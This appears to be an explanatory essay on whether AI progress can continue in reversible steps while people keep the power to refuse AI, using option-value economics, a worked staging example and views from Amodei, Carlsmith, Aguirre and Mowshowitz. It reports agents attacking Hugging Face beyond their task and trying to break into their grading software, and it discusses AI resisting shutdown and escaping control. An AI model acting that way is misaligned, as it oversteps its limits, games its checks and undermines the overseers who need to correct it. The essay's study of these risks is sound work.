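# Reversible paths for AI development: whether progress can continue while people keep the power to refuse

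## What it means to be able to refuse AI

Effective refusal is people's practical ability to stop, withdraw or decline an AI system without consequences they would find unacceptable. A legal right to refuse is weaker, since a person or government can have that right but be unable to bear the consequences of using it. In 2026, whether AI can keep improving without destroying this ability became a subject of public debate. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, described a world approaching the point where key decisions across society could pass from people to machines. One proposed answer is a reversible path, in which people can undo, or at least halt, each step of development if it turns out badly.

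As of December 2026, AI agents (models that plan and carry out long pieces of work with software tools) often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Finishing reliably is a stricter test than finishing often, but the increase is still large. The report also estimated that at least 700 million people used AI each week, and more than a billion people now use it. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to the newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?*, AI wrote 80% of new code in May at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

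That last figure matters for refusal because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good foresaw such an "intelligence explosion" decades ago. Teslo (2026) found in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco now expect the process to begin within months. If they are right, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would be voting on systems several generations out of date. Teslo also spoke to someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity and did not much like the prospect. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejected any such "handover" in a social media post in November, warning that people could lose control of self-improving systems (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

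### Four levels of refusal

An individual can refuse to use an AI system, or refuse to let others use it on them. Illinois law formally gives job applicants the second power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, a section of a state law on video interviews in force since January 2020, an employer who wants software to analyse recorded interviews must first notify applicants, explain how the software works and what kinds of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. The employer may not run the analysis on anyone who does not consent. But the section does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview, and a National Law Review commentary published before the law took effect pointed out that an employer need not consider an applicant who refuses.

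So the applicant still has the full right to refuse but loses the job. How much this hurts depends on how many other employers use the software. While most still have people watch the recordings, an applicant who refuses loses one opening among many. Once nearly all of them use the software, refusing means giving up on most of the labour market, even though the statute has not changed.

An organisation can remove a system it already uses. The US Department of Defense tried this in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The order to commanders allowed exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic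 AI technology*.

The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude, even though it could order its staff to stop using it. Claude was built into Maven, the department's main platform for intelligence data, and any substitute needed new security approval. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted the head of one contractor, who thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The department announced in October that it had stopped using Claude, but its people had still been using it in operations against Iran a week earlier, according to the sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

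A lack of legal authority did not cause the delay. Anthropic won a case in California against wider federal restrictions, but MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Department of Defense's own exclusion of the company on 25 September. By then the deadline had passed with Claude still running. The department also gave up only one supplier, and it signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the same months. The episode is good evidence that a determined organisation can replace one AI system with another, though with some difficulty. It provides very little evidence about whether the same organisation could do without AI.

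A state can ban a system or order its maker to recall it. Recalling a closed model is technically simple because it runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can stop serving it. An open-weight model is harder to recall because anybody can download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. The developer cannot force a safety fix onto those copies either, so Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. A government can still punish people it finds running the model.

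The same report estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds and developers keep publishing weights, a state has less than a year after an ability first appears in which a recall could still work.

Finally, the world can halt a whole line of development. This requires restraint from every state that could continue it alone, and refusals at the other levels do not amount to a global halt. Hundreds of millions of people could give up chatbots while a few laboratories kept training larger models. A national ban binds only the laboratories subject to that nation's law.

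### The hard and soft points of no return

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways people could lose the power to refuse AI. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point of no return comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not, because too much depends on them. That dependence could be economic, military, diplomatic, or romantic. The essay argues that the soft point is roughly as hard to come back from as the hard one, that people who worry about AI underrate it, and that it will quite likely come first.

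The soft point plausibly comes before the hard point. To reach the hard point, AI systems, perhaps acting in groups, must be able to defeat the people trying to stop them. The soft point can arrive through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, each sensible on its own. This doesn't require any AI to be hostile or very cunning.

One commenter objected to the word "return". In one wording, the essay ties the soft point to a lack of geopolitical will to switch the systems off. The commenter replied that political will comes and goes, and questioned whether its absence today makes anything final. It could come back if Xi Jinping decided that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field) had to be stopped, and lined China up behind him. It could also come back if AI wrecked the labour market, the state failed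 to help, and voters elected parties that oppose the technology.

The essayist blamed the wording and narrowed the claim. The soft point comes when governments and societies are so captive that no independent will to govern AI is left to revive. This version survives the objection but is much harder to observe. Only a failed attempt to refuse would show people inside a society that it had passed the point and was not just in a temporary lull. The commenter admitted that the election scenario is also weak because four years is a very long time at the present speed of AI. If the will to govern AI returned only after the systems had become able to resist, it would be too late.

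Another participant brought up a small case from 2025. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying customers because the public liked it. OpenAI could have chosen not to restore it, so the case shows only that users' attachment to a model can influence a company's commercial decision. The same participant would put the true point of no return at the moment when even the people in power can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), or can no longer act on the discovery.

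People can lose influence over AI gradually, so there may be no single moment when they lose the power to refuse it. But they can track how long refusing takes and what they would lose by refusing, while that information is still useful.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

Someone who calls a step in AI development reversible may mean that people can switch the system off, undo its effects, or go back to the earlier way of doing things.

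Switching a system off is the least demanding form of refusal. It prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) notes that when a supervisor withdraws an ability from a group of cooperating agents, learned knowledge and physical consequences may persist.

Undoing effects is harder, even for a single action by a single agent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants it back must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Publication breaks the last requirement at once, because readers will still know what a public message contained after an agent deletes it. In many other cases the best available remedy is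 compensation, where the person affected agrees to accept some remaining difference from the earlier state.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools that AI agents can call and put 115 of them in the class whose actions are hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts, and shaky. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 matched the original ratings. Another 67 moved toward the harder-to-undo end and six moved the other way, so the original ratings may well understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

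Their experiments also showed that going back can destroy legitimate work. Restoring a file from a saved copy recovers the old text but erases whatever a colleague has added since. A hospital or ministry that wanted to remove an AI system after five years would face the same problem on a larger scale, because all the legitimate work done in that time would depend on the system. This is why Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define irreversible decisions by the expected physical, strategic, legal, financial or political cost of reversing them. By this definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a step can become harder to reverse over time without anyone making another decision.

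Resuming the earlier way of working requires people who still know how to work that way. Direct evidence on whether people keep these skills is scarce even in medicine, where researchers have worried about losing them for years. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that provided such evidence. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors' rate of detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% across 795 procedures to 22.4% across 648.

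The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, it set in within three months and among experienced doctors. A clinic could then switch the software off in a minute and still not have its old detection rate back. Shu and Wei expect a similar decline in supervision, because human oversight tends to become a formality as institutions route more decisions through AI. Officials can still reject the AI's proposals, but they have less and less basis for doing so.

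### Four positions

Views on what to do fall roughly into four camps. Supporters of a reversible path would let AI grow more capable in steps that people can halt or undo, and would take each step only after judging the results of the last. Others would stop short of superintelligence because they doubt anyone could undo that step. Advocates of speed reply that delay also harms people, including those who will die of diseases that better AI might have helped cure. Still others accept a handover, in which people transfer authority over important decisions to AI systems, provided its terms keep later choices open.

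## The case for continuing in steps that can be undone

The main argument for a reversible path comes from environmental economics in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain effects as certain. They asked how a planner should decide whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land is worth untouched. They found a reason to hold back that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

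### The value of waiting to learn

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with a forest. Its owner can clear it for farmland now, or leave it for one period and then choose. The owner knows what the farmland would earn, but the forest might or might not contain very valuable genetic information. In the chapter's invented figures, clearing the forest after waiting brings 140, while preserving it brings 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case. An owner who cleared the forest at the start can no longer preserve it, even after learning that it was valuable.

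Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The OECD calculates it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best decision that commits at once, where expected value is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The difference is positive only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker would learn something by waiting.

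Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give a more exact definition. Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later. Let x\* be the best first choice for someone who expects to learn a lot, and x\*\* the best first choice for someone who expects to learn less. The irreversibility effect holds when

|x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|

The best choice is always at least as flexible when people expect to learn more as when they don't. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed this for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the project. Acting now can still be the best choice, however much people expect to learn, if the benefits are large enough.

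Economists later found exceptions to the irreversibility effect and disagreed about how common they are. Narain and colleagues argued that the effect holds more widely than others had thought, because several conditions treated as necessary for it were only sufficient. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* still reports that the effect can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

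Option value also varies a lot between cases. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about paying for cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, and found that the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what people would pay on average.

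Option value doesn't automatically favour the slower choice, because waiting can be irreversible too. In climate policy, a government that acts early may spend money it can't recover, but delay allows warming that can't be undone. AI policy has a similar problem if people die while waiting for treatments that better AI would have produced.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Many effects of a new technology appear only when large numbers of people use it. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, built his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* around this difficulty. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

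*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how this happens. People and institutions adapt their behaviour to the technology, and some of them gain an interest in keeping it. Those groups then obstruct controls that experience has shown to be desirable.

Collingridge thought people could reduce the problem by choosing their technologies carefully. He recommended options with a low control cost, his term for what it costs to remedy a mistaken decision. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix mistakes quickly and that mistakes make little difference to the final result. He saw long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. In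 general, he advised against decisions that people cannot take incrementally.

By these standards frontier AI is a mixed case. A company can replace one closed model with another fairly easily. The data centres that train and run the models are much closer to Collingridge's bad examples because they are large, expensive and specialised. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast growing demand for electricity and build power stations to meet it, and consumers then adjust to the larger supply, so demand grows as forecast. Companies that build computing capacity ahead of demand could create the same circle. The industry as a whole might then become very hard to shrink, even if every model in it could be replaced.

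Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain real influence over it. Any plan to proceed in steps has the same gap until it names the people who will judge whether the previous step went well.

### A worked example

Option value is a reason to wait, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that waiting may teach too little, because people have to use a technology to understand it. An example with invented numbers shows when a small first stage is better than either waiting or full use.

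Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and people could use it in two periods. If the system is safe, full use earns 10 per period and half-scale use earns 5. If it is dangerous, full use causes a permanent loss of 200, while half-scale use causes a loss of 10 provided the operators withdraw the system. Assume for now that one period of either waiting or half-scale use reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous.

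| Choice in the first period | Total if safe (95%) | Total if dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 20 | −200 | 9 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Half-scale use, with withdrawal certain to work | 15 | −10 | 13.75 |

Waiting gives up the first period's earnings but avoids the loss completely, so it is slightly better than immediate full use. Its option value is only 0.5. The half-scale stage does much better than both because it earns something while people learn.

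But the figure of 13.75 assumes that withdrawal always works. Let r be the probability that it works, and suppose that a failed withdrawal leads to the full loss of 200. The half-scale stage is then worth

0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × [10r + 200(1 − r)] = 4.25 + 9.5r

This beats waiting only when r is above about 0.55. When r is below 0.5, the half-scale stage is worse than even immediate full use, because it gives up half of the first period's earnings and adds too little safety. Adding more periods doesn't change either threshold, since a safe system is in full use from the second period onward under all three choices.

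The case for proceeding in steps therefore depends on r. A developer who cannot explain how it would withdraw the system has not yet given a reason to start small rather than wait. The value of r can be high for a closed model, although customers may struggle without the model, as the Pentagon did, but it is close to zero for an open-weight model once people have saved copies.

The threshold also depends on how much damage a failure does. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, r has to exceed about 0.96. If the loss is 200 for failed full use but only 100 for a failed half-scale stage, r only has to exceed about 0.06. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about staging. One may expect a small deployment to do only small damage, while the other may think that a system able to escape control at half scale could go on to do everything it would have done at full scale.

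In practice, r has to include the chance of noticing the danger. If half-scale use reveals a dangerous system 75% of the time, and withdrawal then works 75% of the time, the chance that both happen is about 56%, which is barely enough. A longer stage gives people more time to notice harm but also more time to become dependent. Suppose a short stage has a 50% chance of revealing the danger and a 90% chance of successful withdrawal after that, for a combined 45%. A medium stage might have chances of 80% and 75%, for a combined 60%, and a long one 95% and 45%, for about 43%. With these numbers, only the medium stage is better than waiting. If dependence grew a little faster, no stage of any length would be better.

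So far, the developer has learned as much by waiting as by using the system. Suppose instead that waiting reveals the truth only with probability q. If it reveals nothing, the developer faces the same 5% risk with one period left. Full use is then worth −0.5, so the developer does better to give up on the system. Waiting is therefore worth 9.5q, which is more than full use at once only if q is above about 0.95. If q is lower, the half-scale stage has to beat full use at once rather than waiting, and the threshold for r falls from 0.55 to 0.5.

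The change is bigger when the possible loss is bigger. With a loss of 2,000 and no learning from waiting, the best alternative to a half-scale stage is never to use the system, and the threshold for r falls from about 0.96 to about 0.86. People who doubt that laboratory study can replace experience should therefore accept somewhat riskier stages, but they still need withdrawal to be very reliable when the possible loss is large.

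### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator faces a harder problem than the developer in this example, because the company building the technology may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model that includes both ways of learning.

In each period a company chooses a level for its technology, and that level can never fall. The level could stand for how widely the company deploys a system or how far it develops one. A higher level increases society's gain if the technology is good and its loss if the technology is bad. The company learns both by raising the level and by waiting. The two can interact, since some side effects become visible only with time. The company may know more than the regulator at every point.

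The company is also more willing to take risks than society is. In the model, its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff. This covers both a company that captures an outsized share of the gains and one that escapes part of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level in each period. The company pays nothing at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using its own information. It can raise the cap faster after good news and may hold it still after bad news.

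Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that no rule, including any tax on scale, guarantees society a better result in the worst case than the speed limit does. This is true whatever the company learns privately and whatever risk-loving preferences it has. They first show that no rule can guarantee more than society would get if the regulator ran the technology itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. They then show that society does at least this well under the speed limit. A company may go slower than the limit, perhaps because it has private bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since the company likes risk more than society does, a slowdown that is good for the company is also good for society.

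Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator would keep to its rule. A regulator may want to change policy partway through, and a company that expects this can act to influence the new policy. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would clearly serve it better from then on. Assuming the technology has a finite number of levels, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that makes the worst case as good as possible.

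These results rest on demanding assumptions. The model has one company and no foreign rival. The regulator can see the technology's level and enforce the cap perfectly. It can know less than the company, but it starts from the same estimate of the danger. A real regulator that began by badly underestimating the danger would set the cap too high. Neither theorem gives a number for the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to monitor it.

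The model also assumes that nobody can reverse a step. It supports steps that people can halt, which is a weaker requirement than being able to undo them. Gradual progress is still useful in the model because harm grows smoothly with the level, so a small enough step does limited damage. This resembles the version of the worked example in which failure at half scale does much less harm than failure at full scale. The assumption that harm grows smoothly is doubtful for loss of control. If systems became able to resist people at a particular level of ability, all the steps below that level might go well, and people might learn little from them about the next one.

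Waiting has another benefit if people can use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a bad technology can become good, for instance when safety researchers find a fix or a government passes a law. They assume that such fixes come no more easily at larger scales. The speed limit is still the best rule against the worst case and the only time-consistent one, but the regulator must now account for possible fixes when setting it.

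They were not calling for an immediate slowdown. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They thought policy action might still be some way off.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Three months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building those systems, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wants companies to keep training models and making technical progress, but to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

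One of Amodei's reasons is recursive self-improvement, which he saw as the main cause of drastically faster progress since about the summer of 2026. He warned that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. In the worked example, faster improvement shortens each period, so people have less time to notice a problem with one model before the company replaces it with a stronger one.

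His other reason is the July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

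The incident is an example of learning by doing. While the damage was still small, developers got evidence about how large groups of agents behave, which is what a staged path is supposed to provide. The incident also shows the weakness of relying on stages, because the agents attacked another company before their developer stopped them.

Amodei considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, and his reason fits the economics well. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if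 researchers used it well.

So Amodei is claiming that q, the chance that waiting teaches people what they need to know, has risen because researchers now have better systems to study. This is plausible, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for it, since what people learn from waiting can depend on how advanced the technology is. But the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, because next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's. They will also be more dangerous and more deeply embedded in the economy. Someone who accepts Amodei's answer for 2023 still needs a way to tell when the models have become informative enough, and Amodei doesn't give a general test.

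According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to make operations inside the companies more reliable, do alignment research, test for longer, and work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). To gain that time, he would start with embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, he wants governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states.

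The Indian Express also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might benefit from a slowdown that kept its competitors behind, which is a fair reason to examine the proposal closely. But people at Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, said similar things. A few days before Amodei's essay, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in the blog post *Pacing consensus*. Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Their agreement makes it less likely that pacing is just a way for Anthropic to protect its lead, although a slower race could still suit all the established companies.

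By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

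Amodei also objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as the worked example does with its 5%. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That strengthens the case for taking time, provided developers spend it on those things.

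### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith makes the most careful general case for restraint in a 2026 essay. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He argues that safety work takes time, and that developers who don't have enough of it at each stage may build systems that kill or disempower everyone. Having AI do the research helps, but how much time the AI has still matters. Opponents of restraint can deny that there are realistic scenarios where survival requires slowing down. If they admit that there are some, Carlsmith thinks they are in effect accepting that humanity dies in all of them.

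The part of his case that best fits a reversible path is "building the brakes", his term for giving people the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Someone can support building the brakes without believing it is time to use them. In the worked example, the half-scale stage is worth 4.25 + 9.5r, where r is the chance of successful withdrawal. Each 10-point rise in r therefore adds 0.95 to the stage's value, and would add more if a failure did more damage. A society could reasonably give up as much as 0.95 in value for each such improvement in the brakes before it knew whether the system was dangerous.

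Carlsmith also prefers something like a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer has to meet stated safety conditions before moving to the next level of ability. He thinks people are wrong to imagine restraint as one long pause, after which the race resumes as before. The system he prefers needs a way to stop dangerous work, which he calls red-lighting, and a way to approve work that has become safe enough, which he calls green-lighting. Meanwhile, it has to let safety research continue, including research on real AI systems. A ban with no route to approval would be simpler, but he doubts that countries could sustain one for decades and thinks they would be less likely to adopt it at all.

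To judge how much delay would be worthwhile, Carlsmith starts with an idealised world in which restraint works perfectly and has no side effects. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, it would have to cut that risk by 1 percentage point.

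Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades, but nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk. Because delay has downsides, he also criticises some of his allies for demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting restrictions, or for ignoring how quickly safety is improving.

Governments can monitor large data centres and the few companies that make the most advanced chips, but they would find it far harder to stop people from inventing more efficient training methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and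 a half. Progress in efficiency would probably slow during a pause, particularly if researchers had less computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

He also accepts that restraint can do harm. Democratic countries could lose their lead over authoritarian ones, although he argues that rivals may have good reason to go slowly if they expect each other to do the same. His greatest worry is that enforcing restraint across the world could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve or forbid new models without owning any, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them, but no neutral body can do this internationally. Countries might merge their AI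 projects, or one country might use military superiority to impose limits on everyone else. The rest of the world could then find it very hard to refuse the AI systems that country chose to build.

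## The case for stopping short of superintelligence

Small steps protect people only if each one can be undone. Some writers think nobody could undo building superintelligence, so a reversible path has to end before it. In the worked example's terms, they put r, the chance that withdrawal works, close to zero and the possible loss very high. With r at zero and a loss of 2,000, the half-scale stage is worth −85.75, while waiting is worth between 0 and 9.5, depending on how much people learn from it. With those numbers, people should wait rather than take even the small first step.

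### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the fullest case for this position. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause. He considers "human-level AI" a poor place to draw a line, because people's abilities differ enormously at any task, and an AI can be far better than people at one task and much worse at another.

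He looks instead at three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having all three at or above the level of top human experts. Superintelligence outperforms even large groups of experts working together.

A system that lacks one of the three properties is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. An "oracle" might answer hard questions on any subject but take no action. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being capable enough to do much harm. A system with all three properties has none of these limits, and it could replace people outright.

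Aguirre expects people to lose control of such systems partly by giving it away. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions, so she has to use it too. It works many times faster than she does, and she can't follow how it gets its results, but its advice is consistently good. Eventually her job is just to click "yes, go ahead". Once most decision-makers are in her position, society has reached the soft point of no return, where people can't turn the systems off any more than they can turn off the internet or capitalism.

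AI systems might also take control. Power and resources help with almost any goal, and a system can't pursue its goal after people have switched it off. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist human control unless it cares about what people want, and Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to make it care.

Some developers hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Even if each step seems to work, whether GM does what the fern wants will depend almost entirely on how much the people running it care about ferns.

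The argument about giving control away is the stronger of the two because it needs only competition and AI that works well. The fern comparison leaves out that developers also train and test each new model themselves. Aguirre admits that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and hopes some very different design could be provably safe.

### What Aguirre would still allow

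Aguirre wants AI to keep improving, but as what he calls Tool AI, systems that stay under guaranteed human control. Many of the most useful systems are narrow and need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

Many systems could also fall between narrow and fully general. A developer could spend half its computing budget on a general model and the other half on making that model excel at a small range of tasks. The result might be superhuman in one area of medicine and close to human elsewhere. Developers could also combine several components in ways that people can follow, so that no single part comes close to AGI. If a system acted on its own, its developer would have to state the probability of a failure and justify the estimate.

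To keep development within these bounds, Aguirre proposes two adjustable caps on computation. One limits the total computation that goes into a model's output to 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times his estimate for training GPT-4. The other limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, which he estimates is roughly what OpenAI's o3 would have needed to solve a set of visual puzzles as fast as a person. Under this cap, a system as efficient as o3 could solve such puzzles at human speed, but not a hundred times faster.

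The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that they won't stop AGI unless they are quite low, so for AGI he relies mainly on liability and licensing. Companies that build systems with high levels of all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive would face lighter rules. He expects companies to respond by not building AGI until they can control it.

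One difficulty, which Aguirre notes, is that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others. He adds that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. In March 2025 he wrote that most systems could not carry out complex plans requiring high accuracy. Agents now often do this in programming. He drew his line well beyond what systems could do then, but the best current systems are much closer to it.

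### Whether people could stay in charge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argued on 4 December 2026 that nobody has a workable plan for building superintelligence while people keep the final say. Every alternative to handing control to AI that he knows of is either worse or "severely unstable". The only plan he considers no more doomed than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

Dean Ball describes one source of this instability in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, although he opposes the outcome. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its rivals' employees can, even when those employees use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them from the process. Competitors that keep people in charge then lose business, so that arrangement lasts only while nobody can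 gain much by abandoning it.

Mowshowitz tests his claim against a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones that no misaligned system would become powerful enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz replies that even a better path would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

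Solving alignment wouldn't be enough for him either. In *AI #197*, published the same week, he wrote that once a superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives to a handover look even worse. Since nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, he thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

Mowshowitz's argument rests on his not having found a better plan, and he says he would welcome one. His objection also applies to the ban he favours, because a country that secretly built superintelligence could gain a lot over countries that had agreed not to. But enforcing a ban would mainly require inspectors to find out who is training very large models, whereas keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems would require someone to check indefinitely how companies, ministries and armies everywhere make their decisions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett,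 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. A ban is probably the more stable arrangement for as long as training needs so much equipment.

### Stopping now or at human level

Many people who want a limit would apply it only when AI reaches human level. They think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level systems would greatly help with safety research. Amodei argues for pacing on similar grounds.

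Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He gives four reasons to expect a pause at that point to be harder:

- Human-level AI would be so valuable that the companies selling it would lobby intensely against a pause.
- AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up work on capabilities, and probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what used to take a team of PhDs, governments would struggle to catch secret research.
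- A company that planned to spend its lead on safety at the last minute would face a certain loss if it stopped and only an uncertain disaster if it carried on. Dickens doubts that anyone could judge the risk rationally under that pressure.
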